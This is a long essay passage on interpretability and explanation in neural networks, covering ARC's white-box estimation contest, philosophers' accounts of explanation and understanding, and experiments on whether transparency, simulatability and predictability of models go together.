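The first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, went against this expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. One contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, gives a squared error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for an improved form of sampling and 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a deductive method that ARC supplied as an example. That example tracks only means and correlations,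 so a better deductive method was possible.

For the second phase, the organisers used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make deductive methods more competitive. In September, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth, published a full account, *Everything we tried*. It reports a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's example, while using a quarter of the budget. On the contest's measure, which combines error and computation, this deductive method was about 200 times better than sampling, and the leaders did better still.

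This phase closed on 17 October, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 15 November, but no final ranking seems to be public yet. Together, the two phases support ARC's view for wide networks of moderate depth. They also suggest that depth is a serious obstacle, even in networks with no learned structure.

### What counts as deduction?

Without the word "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be trivial, because random sampling already achieves the required speed and average error. Yet ARC has no formal definition of the word.

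ARC illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose an explanation gives reason to expect an average output of 0, and an estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the outputs for those 100 inputs and give no structural reason to expect similar outputs for the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator should not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

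This makes the distinction clear in simple cases. ARC's rule of thumb is that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, though ARC says the rule is not entirely correct. 504aldo's method from the contest is harder to classify. 504aldo roughly halved the error by assuming that one set of quantities in each layer is proportional to another, and fitted the proportions to eight example networks. The method doesn't sample inputs when it makes an estimate, but it relies partly on a pattern observed in examples, and 504aldo calls the reason for the pattern an open question. It is therefore unclear whether the method is deductive or inductive.

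ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave such cases to ARC's discretion, but state that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on finely tuned constants. ARC responds to the general complaint by saying that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its research. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but someone outside ARC could not use it to settle a disagreement.

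The amount of surprise also depends on which alternatives we count. In the circuit, noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit of surprise because ARC assumes it could only have been an AND or an OR. If it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates, the same observation would add 4 bits. In the ten-weight network, swapping the two hidden units reverses some of the signs without changing any output. Two patterns of signs would therefore have worked equally well, so we could count 13 bits instead of 14. ARC's researchers accept that the choice of alternatives is somewhat arbitrary, and they have not found a general way to make it. The choice hardly matters when the totals are 256, 107 and 23 bits, but we should not treat the difference between 107.25 and 107.17 as meaningful.

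This resembles the problem of choosing a language in which to measure description length. Surprise accounting and the minimum description length principle have a similar motivation, but they are used to answer different questions. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, the minimum description length principle would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That is the best summary of the data, but it doesn't explain why this circuit, with its 15 gates and scattered NOTs, always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and scores explanations of its behaviour, so unlike a test of behavioural faithfulness, it cannot favour a description merely because it gives the right outputs.

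The view's most controversial feature is that nobody has to understand the explanation. ARC expects the structure of most networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. It imagines explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and these may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. To us, such an explanation could look much like a printout of a language model's weights, which was one of the clear cases of something that does not explain the model. The difference is that an algorithm could use the explanation to estimate the chance of a rare disaster with far less computation than it would take by running the network.

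ARC replies that this is what it needs for safety, and that insisting on human understanding would limit researchers to a partial account. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". This position is consistent, and such an estimate could be extremely valuable. But an engineer who used it might learn that a model will fail once in a billion conversations and still not know why.

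## Explanatory as understood by someone

Some philosophers would deny that ARC's explanations for algorithms explain anything, because they hold that an explanation always answers somebody's question. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known advocate of this view, called explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context" (quoted in Schuster and Boge, 2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*).

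Räz illustrates the role of context with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who wonders why Adam ate it, rather than someone else, may be satisfied to learn that nobody else was there. Someone who wonders why he chose the apple over the pie needs to hear that Adam is watching his diet. Both answers are true, but neither helps the person who asked the other question. Similarly, when a model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, or why the bank uses that model at all.

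Even an answer to the right question can be too difficult for the person who asked it, so this view also needs an account of what it takes to understand an answer.

### What a person who understands can do

Many philosophers define understanding partly by what a person can do, and *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same approach for AI. A feeling of understanding is not enough, since students' ratings of explanations did not show whether the students could predict a model's outputs.

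According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, we understand a phenomenon if we have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to people who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. We can try this on an example from *What is Interpretability?* by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. Two hidden units are enough:

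h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  y = h₁ + h₂

A reader familiar with ReLU can see at once that the output is never negative and that 3 and −3 give the same result. The description is intelligible to that reader, but not to someone who has never heard of ReLU. Intelligibility is therefore a relation between a description and a person.

Another philosopher, Alison Hills, holds that understanding why something is so requires a correct belief about what explains it, together with six abilities. Beisbart lists these abilities in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* The table applies them to the fact that the network outputs 3 for the input −3.

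| Ability | What it demands here |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a teacher who says that h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 3 |
| Explain the fact in your own words | Say, for example, "One unit handles positive numbers, and the other makes negative ones positive" |
| Infer the fact from the explanation | Conclude from h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3 that the output is 3 |
| Infer what would follow if things were slightly different | Conclude that the output would be 6 if the weight into h₂ were −2 instead of −1 |
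| Give the right explanation of the fact | When asked why the output is 3, point to h₂ and not h₁ |
| Give the right explanation of a similar fact | When asked why the output for 5 is 5, point to h₁ and not h₂ |

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. De Regt describes a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but, knowing nothing about the greenhouse effect, can't work out what would happen under other conditions.

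Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* describes an experiment that found a similar gap. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice, and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Seeing the system's rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Seeing how a different situation would have changed the advice helped with neither. So anyone who claims that an explanation improves understanding should specify which abilities the explanation improves.

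### Understanding the world with an opaque network

Scientists often use a network only as a tool for understanding something in the world, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that they don't have to understand the network first. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

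In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though counters can be in the minority without moving. At first this showed only how segregation could arise, because nobody had evidence that real people move for this reason. Studies in the early 1990s provided some evidence, and the model could then help to explain segregation in real cities. The model itself had not changed, and nobody needed to know how a computer version worked in detail.

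Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The link is weaker for Deep Patient, which learned to predict 78 medical conditions from the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. This suggests the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease.

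The link is weakest for a network that judged sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which man was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But many of the features it used, such as grooming, were cultural and had nothing to do with those hormones.

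This comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque. To test that, we would have to compare networks with equally strong links but different degrees of opacity. Opacity can also make the link harder to establish, since the developers had to find out that their network used grooming before anyone could object to it.

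Sullivan accepts part of this, agreeing that our understanding would be very limited if we knew only a model's inputs and outputs, and that researchers need at least rough checks of which features a network uses. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that we need more transparency when a wrong conclusion could do more harm. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, adds that even if we knew exactly which features of the world a network tracks, they might be too complex for us to understand.

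### When a prediction gives no understanding

Beisbart considers a deliberately simple case. Researchers trained 32 networks to forecast the weather, using almost no meteorology, and the combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose that a scientist runs a network like these and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart holds that the scientist understands why the storm happened only if five conditions hold:

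- **Explanation:** the scientist has an argument that leads to the storm, includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
- **Correctness:** the explanation is true, or at least fits the central evidence.
- **Acceptance:** the scientist accepts it.
- **Ability:** the scientist can use it to draw inferences, such as those on Hills's list.
- **Justification:** the scientist has good reason to accept it.

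We can write the network's prediction as an argument:

Today's measurements are x.
Tomorrow's weather depends on today's measurements as the function f describes.
Therefore, tomorrow's weather will be f(x).

This resembles one of Hempel's deductions, but the second premise is little more than the claim that the network is right. That premise might break down into laws or causes, but someone who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether it does. Even if the network contains an explanation, the scientist can't state it, and so can't use it or justify accepting it.

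Conventional weather simulations also perform far more calculations than anyone could follow. But their programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, so they know that the simulations contain at least part of an explanation. Beisbart concludes that the problem is the lack of a description that relates the calculations to the weather, rather than the number of calculations.

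The scientist could try to get around this by running the network until they can anticipate its forecasts. Beisbart grants that this skill brings some grasp of how things in the atmosphere are connected, but denies that the scientist thereby understands why the storm happened, because the skill does not rest on an explanation. The scientist could also ask the network what would have happened if the air had been drier. Beisbart replies that any understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together. This reply seems too strict, since meteorologists also need computers to answer such questions. The better reply is that meteorologists know which laws their computers apply.

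Researchers sometimes find an explanation inside a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The orbit-predicting transformer, built without these assumptions, predicted positions almost perfectly but did not yield the law.

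Beisbart accepts that success across an extremely broad range of cases could be evidence that a network has found the relevant laws, but thinks present networks are too narrow to provide it. Large language models may be an exception, since they can do a great variety of tasks. But even if a network succeeded broadly enough, its success would not show us what the explanation is.

### Where Sullivan and Beisbart agree

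These positions are more compatible than they look, because Beisbart's negative conclusion concerns someone who reads off a single prediction. Researchers can learn more by comparing several runs. For example, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) trained a model made of many decision trees on climate data. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences on the climate. This supports the claim that human activity is a partial cause of the warming.

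Beisbart accepts that the researchers could use a network in the same way without knowing its internal workings in detail. They would need to know that the model gets the relevant correlations right and leaves out no important cause, which is the kind of outside evidence Sullivan asks for. They would then have identified one cause, but not the mechanism by which it warms the planet.

There is still disagreement about whether a well-supported link is enough. Beisbart points out that strong evidence that a model tracks correlations in the world may not tell us whether it contains an explanation. A barometer, for example, has a very well-supported link to storms but doesn't explain them. Sullivan could reply that the link has to connect causes in the model to causes in the world. This is a good reply, but to check such a link, we have to know which causes the model identifies. We can find some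 of them by varying the model's inputs, but if they lie in its hidden layers, we have to look inside. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats such networks as phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipses and unlike Newton's law of gravitation, describe a phenomenon without representing what produces it.

### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues reject the idea that an explanation needs someone who understands it. They hold that four standard accounts of explanation apply to networks just as they do to anything else in science. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Páez denies that any of the four accounts applies to networks.

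| Account | How it would apply to the mammogram network | Páez's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | The weights, the pixel values and the rule for choosing a class entail the label | A list of one network's weights is not a general law |
| Statistical laws | The training method and data make accurate labels probable | Details of training are not statistical laws |
| Causal processes | Signals pass between units and change one another | The signals are numbers, so talk of causes is only an analogy |
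| Mechanisms | Units and layers work together to turn an image into a label | The network has no physical parts and activities at this level |

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being one, just as a deduction with a billion premises is still a deduction. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but they treat understanding as a separate matter and say that we can explain things we don't understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, if we only care about positive inputs to the absolute-value network, we can replace an explanation in terms of its two hidden units with the rule "the output equals the input".

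Páez replies that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, and false if it means a true description that somebody can give. Part of the argument is weak. Páez claims that we can't verify the values in a network's hidden layers, partly because many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. But anyone who has the network can read its weights, even if other settings would have worked. Páez's objection to causes is also doubtful, because researchers can change an activation in a running network and see the output change.

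The objection about laws is stronger, and Schuster and Boge share it. A description of one network covers all its possible inputs but concerns a single object, whereas Hempel wanted laws that don't refer to particular things. The result also depends on which accounts we include. Yunus Prasetya objects that networks are not explainable on the unificationist account, which says we explain things by fitting many phenomena into a few patterns of argument. Erasmus and Brunet have since defended their position against this objection. Räz makes the more basic point that fitting the deductive account doesn't achieve much, because some deductions that fit it are bad explanations.

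Erasmus and colleagues are probably right that a complete causal description of a network is an explanation in some sense. But their view has a serious drawback, because the computational trace then explains every output of every network. "Explanatory" no longer distinguishes one model from another, and "highly" has to refer to something else, presumably how well people can understand the explanation. Páez reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and proposes dropping the word "explanation" and asking whether people understand a system well enough to use it, repair it or exploit its weaknesses. We can test whether they do, and the standard can differ between doctors, developers and patients.

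### One definition, many or none

Räz doubts that one definition will cover every case. Researchers ask why a network gave a certain output, and also why networks do well on new data when they have more than enough weights to memorise their training data. An answer to the first question may cite features of one input, while an answer to the second will probably be a piece of statistical theory. Räz hopes we can still list a limited number of reasonable requests for explanation and say what counts as a good answer to each. This would be a theory of explanation, though not a unified one. Schuster and Boge argue that even a single phenomenon can have several good explanations. We might explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics, or by following sunlight through raindrops.

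Others look for a single definition that includes the audience. Fleisher defines a transparent or interpretable system as one that the relevant people can understand, including its developers, its users and those affected by its decisions. For Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, a good explanation gives its audience what they need for whatever they are trying to do. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis and an engineer looking for a bug may then need different explanations of the same output. These proposals are less opposed to pluralism than they seem, because a single definition that mentions an audience and a purpose gives different results for different audiences and purposes.

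According to Erasmus and colleagues, Maya Krishnan argues that the search for a definition of interpretability is misguided because it leads people to treat greater transparency as the only solution to the problems that opaque networks cause. The skin cancer network, for example, was trained mainly on images of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. A hospital could discover this by comparing error rates and deal with it by collecting more images, without finding out how the network works.

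This is a useful warning to anyone who wants an explanation only as a means to safety or fairness. Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* reviews four papers which argue that we don't need to explain opaque algorithms, and finds that responsible AI may still require us to explain them. The warning applies less to science, because scientists often want to understand a phenomenon for its own sake, and error rates don't provide that understanding. Erasmus and colleagues point out that even if Krishnan is right about the other solutions, it doesn't follow that we should stop trying to define interpretability.

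### Stating the audience

Dependence on an audience does not by itself make a definition imprecise. We can include the audience as a variable, as the simulation tests did:

U(e, A, Q, t) = average share of the questions in Q that people in group A answer correctly, given the description e and time t

A simulation test is the special case in which every question asks for one of the model's outputs. Testing for Hills's abilities also requires asking why the model gave an output and what would happen if the model were slightly different.

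Which description scores higher can depend on the audience or the questions. We can describe the absolute-value network with its formula or with the sentence "the output is the input's distance from 0". A child who has never seen ReLU will do better with the sentence. An engineer who wants to know what would happen without h₂ needs the formula, because the sentence doesn't mention hidden units. So neither description is more explanatory until we specify the audience and the questions. Once we do, we can find out which one is by testing people.

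The audience's standards can also change over time. De Regt notes that most scientists in the 17th century found only mechanical contact intelligible, whereas in the 18th, after Newton's success, a force acting at a distance became the model of intelligibility. The score for the same description of a network could similarly rise as researchers get used to new concepts, so A has to specify what the readers already know.

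Räz distinguishes this kind of dependence, which is mostly harmless, from a radical kind in which the context also determines which answers are acceptable. Suppose someone asks for the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the decision. They can choose what counts as a small change, but the network determines which changes would reverse the decision. If the context determined that too, the definition would be trivial.

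Making a description easier for an audience to understand usually involves leaving something out or getting it slightly wrong. Fleisher defends such simplifications by comparing them to idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subjects but still help us understand them. Räz agrees that they can be useful but wants people to label them as idealisations. A simplified account may mislead a layperson who does not know what it leaves out, but listing every omission would bring back the complexity it was meant to avoid. An expert could guide each reader through the differences that matter to them, but this is expensive. The definition therefore also has to state how much error it allows.

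Specifying who must understand an explanation doesn't tell us whether the explanation is correct. Students who had learned that the XOR network computes OR minus AND would predict all four original outputs and confidently explain each one, even if the network computed them another way. To mark their explanations wrong, we must already know how the network computes its outputs. For a large network, we may not know this. We can then still test whether people predict its outputs, including after interventions, but not whether their explanations are correct.

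## Whether transparency, simulatability and predictability go together

Transparency, simulatability and predictability do not always go together, so it matters which of them we mean by "highly explanatory". The XOR network has all three, but many other models do not. In some experiments, a change that made a model more transparent also made it harder for people to simulate.

### Cases that separate them

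Anyone can inspect a large language model with published weights, but nobody can simulate it, since working out a single word by hand would take decades. Conversely, if we know that a sealed box always answers "no", we can give its output for any input without knowing whether it contains a network or a stuck switch. Similarly, Lipton points out that humans have none of the kinds of transparency that researchers want from models, yet we can often guess what a friend will order in a restaurant.

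A model can also be predictable without being simulatable. Wu and colleagues estimated the average outputs of random networks, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units. Such a network has 327,680 weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need almost four days without a break to process one input. The estimation method is no easier to follow by hand, but a computer can use it to estimate the average accurately. Each estimate is for one particular network, not for random networks in general, so it predicts that network's behaviour.

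ARC's network with 432 weights is the reverse. It needs about 2,600 multiplications to find the second-largest of ten numbers. A person could work out one answer on paper in about 22 hours, at 30 seconds per multiplication. But ARC could not deduce from the weights that the network is right 95.3% of the time.

These two cases are weaker than they look, because they compare working out one output with forecasting an average over many inputs. For any single output, simulatability implies predictability, since a person who can work out the output can also forecast it. The 432-weight network's accuracy is also easy to estimate by running the network on a random sample of lists. With 10,000 lists, a computer will typically get within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, though the same work would take about 25 years by hand. So the network's accuracy is unpredictable only if the forecast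 has to be deduced.

Whether transparency implies predictability similarly depends on what counts as a prediction. Anyone with a model's code and a fast enough computer can predict its outputs by running a copy. If this counts, every transparent model is predictable, and predictability is a trivial criterion for such models. If a prediction must take less computation than running the model, a good pseudorandom number generator is transparent but unpredictable.

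### An experiment with apartment prices

The best evidence on whether the criteria go together in practice comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, they varied how a model looked while keeping its predictions the same. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

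Participants estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the other half saw a black box. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were identical for almost every apartment in the test, so any difference in the participants' behaviour should come from how the model was presented.

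In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments and was then tested on twelve. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This measures three things:

- **Simulation:** how close the guess was to the model's prediction.
- **Trust:** how close the participant's own estimate was to the model's prediction on the ten ordinary apartments.
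- **Noticing mistakes:** how far the participant moved away from the model on two odd apartments that it overpriced. The odder one had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

The later experiments changed the prices or the procedure. In the table, "clear" means that people could see the coefficients.

| Experiment | People | Simulation | Trust | Noticing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 (about 250 per group) | Best with the clear two-feature model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
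| 2. Prices cut to typical US levels | 750 (about 150 per group) | Best with the clear two-feature model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
| 3. People estimate every price before they see the model | 1,000 (about 200 per group) | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Some people get a warning about odd apartments | 800 (about 200 per group) | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with clear models, but only without the warning |

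The trust column compares the clear two-feature model, which should have been the easiest to trust, with the eight-feature black box, which should have been the hardest. The results for mistakes in the first two experiments come from the apartment with three bathrooms.

Transparency helped people simulate the model only when the model was small. People who saw all eight coefficients of a larger model, which was still tiny compared with a neural network, were the worst at guessing its predictions, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in both experiments that tested simulation.

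Being able to simulate the model did not make people trust it more. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions (by 0.25 on a five-point scale) than people with the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. Doing so would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people who adjusted its predictions.

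The results on mistakes are the most surprising. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two extra bathrooms, people who could see that each bathroom adds $350,000 corrected it less than people who saw a black box, even though one would expect them to realise that the extra bathrooms had inflated the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the layout.

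They also suggest that good simulation may have done some harm. People with the black box seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price. This poor simulation may have kept their own estimates from rising too far. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and clear models still made people worse at correcting it.

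Yet the researchers were experts looking for the model's mistakes, and they used transparency to find them. They chose the odd apartments because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The same coefficients made the mistakes harder to notice for laypeople who were trying to price an apartment. Whether transparency helps people predict failures therefore depends on who they are and what they are doing.

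The experiments tested only laypeople, on one kind of model and one task, so doctors or engineers might behave differently. But the results show that, even for a linear model, we cannot infer one of these benefits from another.

### Later experiments

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a similar test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They replicated a different study, on whether people prefer models they can adjust, and added a comparison between a black box and an open model. The open model summed separate curves for features such as temperature and time of day, and participants saw the curves.

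Among the 180 people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% used it when it was open and 60.2% when it was a black box. The average error was 109 bicycles with the open model and 116 with the black box. Neither difference was statistically significant. This agrees with the result on trust in the apartment study, but it is weak evidence that transparency has no effect. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect a difference in error as small as the one they saw. By contrast, letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who used the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

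Transparency may even make people feel that they understand less. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the participants who received no explanation of a forecasting model reported understanding it best. This may be because only the others had been asked to make sense of the statistics, and so discovered how much they didn't understand.

Similar experiments with language models usually show people the model's written reasoning. This text is an output of the network and may not describe the calculations inside it, so showing it does not provide transparency in the sense used so far. But many users treat it as showing how the model reached its answer.

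In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems that the participants probably could not solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the answers either without an explanation or with one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

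| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". This seems too harsh on the full reasoning, which in their study raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. But it did not help people catch wrong answers, while arguments for and against did. Each group had 25 people, so none of these differences is very reliable.

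The participants rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful explanations of how the model had reached its answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found a similar pattern among 100 people, who rated their understanding of a model's raw reasoning at 3.46 on average, compared with 4.55 for a summary. The text closest to the model's actual process was harder to follow than text written for readers.

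Readers also often fail to check the steps they are shown. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral question, with or without a deliberate error. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the texts that had none. Confident wording made them less likely to notice errors and left their trust about the same.

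Trust correlated strongly with agreeing with the model's verdict (0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust a verdict they like without examining the reasoning. This may be partly right, but the negative correlation would also appear if readers sensibly lowered their trust when they spotted an error. Average trust did fall, from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.33 for reasoning with a contradiction. The omissions are more worrying because most readers missed them.

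Hong and Roth asked people to predict the model's next answer, which none of these three studies did. They found that explanations greatly increased people's confidence but barely improved their predictions. The results varied with the type of question. When the new question changed an assumption behind the original one, people correctly predicted only 36% of GPT-4's answers before seeing its explanation and 40% afterwards, both worse than guessing yes or no at random. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question.

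The kind of task may matter too. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement for medical suggestions. They suspect that simulation tests suit tasks that rely on skill better than those that rely on knowledge. This is plausible because a rule such as "mention who was involved" applies to every article, whereas a fact about one illness is little help in predicting what the model will say about another.

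### Facts and word meanings

The table below applies the three criteria to four kinds of model. The linear model is the two-feature apartment model with its coefficients visible, and the lookup table is a printed list with one output for each possible input.

| Model | Transparent? | Simulatable? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small linear model | Yes | Yes, with a little arithmetic | Yes. Its average prediction is its prediction for the average apartment |
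| Lookup table | Every entry is visible, but nothing shows why it is there | Yes, by finding the entry | Single outputs, yes. Averages require adding up the entries, unless they follow a pattern |
| Network with 432 weights | Every weight is visible, but ARC worked out the roles of only 5 of 16 hidden units | Yes, if a day on paper is a reasonable time | Accuracy is easy to sample, but ARC could not deduce it |
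| Large language model with published weights | Every weight is visible, but most have no known role | Not from the weights, and only partly from explanations | Loss, often. Single outputs, reliably only by running a copy |

Only the small linear model clearly meets all three criteria. People who base their idea of an explanatory model on such cases may not notice that the three criteria are distinct, because a small enough model meets them all.

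Some disagreements about the other rows are factual. If someone deduces the accuracy of the 432-weight network, that entry will have to change for everybody. How well doctors can predict a language model's answers when they can see its explanations is also a factual question, as is whether showing engineers a network's weights helps them find its mistakes. The apartment study shows how to test such claims, and that plausible guesses about them can be wrong.

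Other disagreements are about what words mean, and experiments on a network can't settle them. Two people can agree on all the known facts about the 432-weight network and still disagree about whether it is transparent, because one requires only access to the weights and the other requires knowing what the weights do. They can also disagree about whether a day is a reasonable time, or whether sampling counts as prediction.

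The word "simulatability" also has more than one meaning. According to Poché and colleagues, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from an explanation of the model. Lipton's test instead requires a person to work through the model's calculations. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore report opposite results about the same language model without either making a mistake.

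Many disputes mix questions of fact with questions of definition. Lipton argues that the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks means little without a fixed definition of "interpretable". Someone may define "highly explanatory" as transparent, but they still have to test whether a highly explanatory model is easier to predict or safer to rely on, because those are claims about what people do with the model.

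## Whether large networks have explanations that can be found

A definition of "highly explanatory" could be precise and still apply to no large network if large networks had no good explanations. The same would be true in practice if good explanations existed but took too much time or computation to find.

### Do good explanations exist?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like a trained network. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture may fail if networks use what they call alien concepts, which a network needs for its calculations but which people could not grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time. A concept that is merely unfamiliar is not alien, because people can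 learn it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true, and leave its exact statement and proof to others. They do offer an analogy: any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other. But someone with enough paper could simulate a network and end up with only a computational trace. The principle is also limited to systems "within some explanatory complexity class", and nobody has defined these classes. Until somebody does, a defender could save the principle by placing any network that resists explanation outside the class.

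In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again that year, describes ARC's research as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. An explanation is good in this sense if a deductive analysis based on it roughly agrees with experiment, even if nobody understands the explanation.

One of Christiano's examples is how often random numbers are prime. A number near a million is prime if no prime up to 1,000 divides it. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, and so on. If these facts were unrelated, the share of primes would be

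(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) … (1 − 1/997) ≈ 8.1%

The true share is about 7.2%. The difference arises because divisibility by one large prime is not independent of divisibility by others. For example, a number near a million can't be divisible by three different primes above 100. A fuller analysis gives 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 7.2%.

Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually made the analysis match the results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the underlying idea the "no coincidence principle", which holds that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Christiano thinks networks are more complex than other computations but not fundamentally different, and he considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

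This track record is good evidence, but it is probably biased. Mathematicians and physicists tend to work on phenomena they have some hope of explaining, and they can always count a failure as a case that nobody has explained yet. Most of their successes also concern systems with short descriptions, such as billiard balls on a table, whereas a large network has billions of weights fitted to a huge dataset.

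One argument against the existence of good explanations comes from computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. Wolfram's best-known example starts with a row of 0s and 1s and computes each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it:

new cell = left XOR (middle OR right)

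The rows soon look random, and Wolfram suspects that no shortcut gives the value of a cell in the millionth row. If networks are like this, we could not work out their outputs from anything much shorter than the computational trace.

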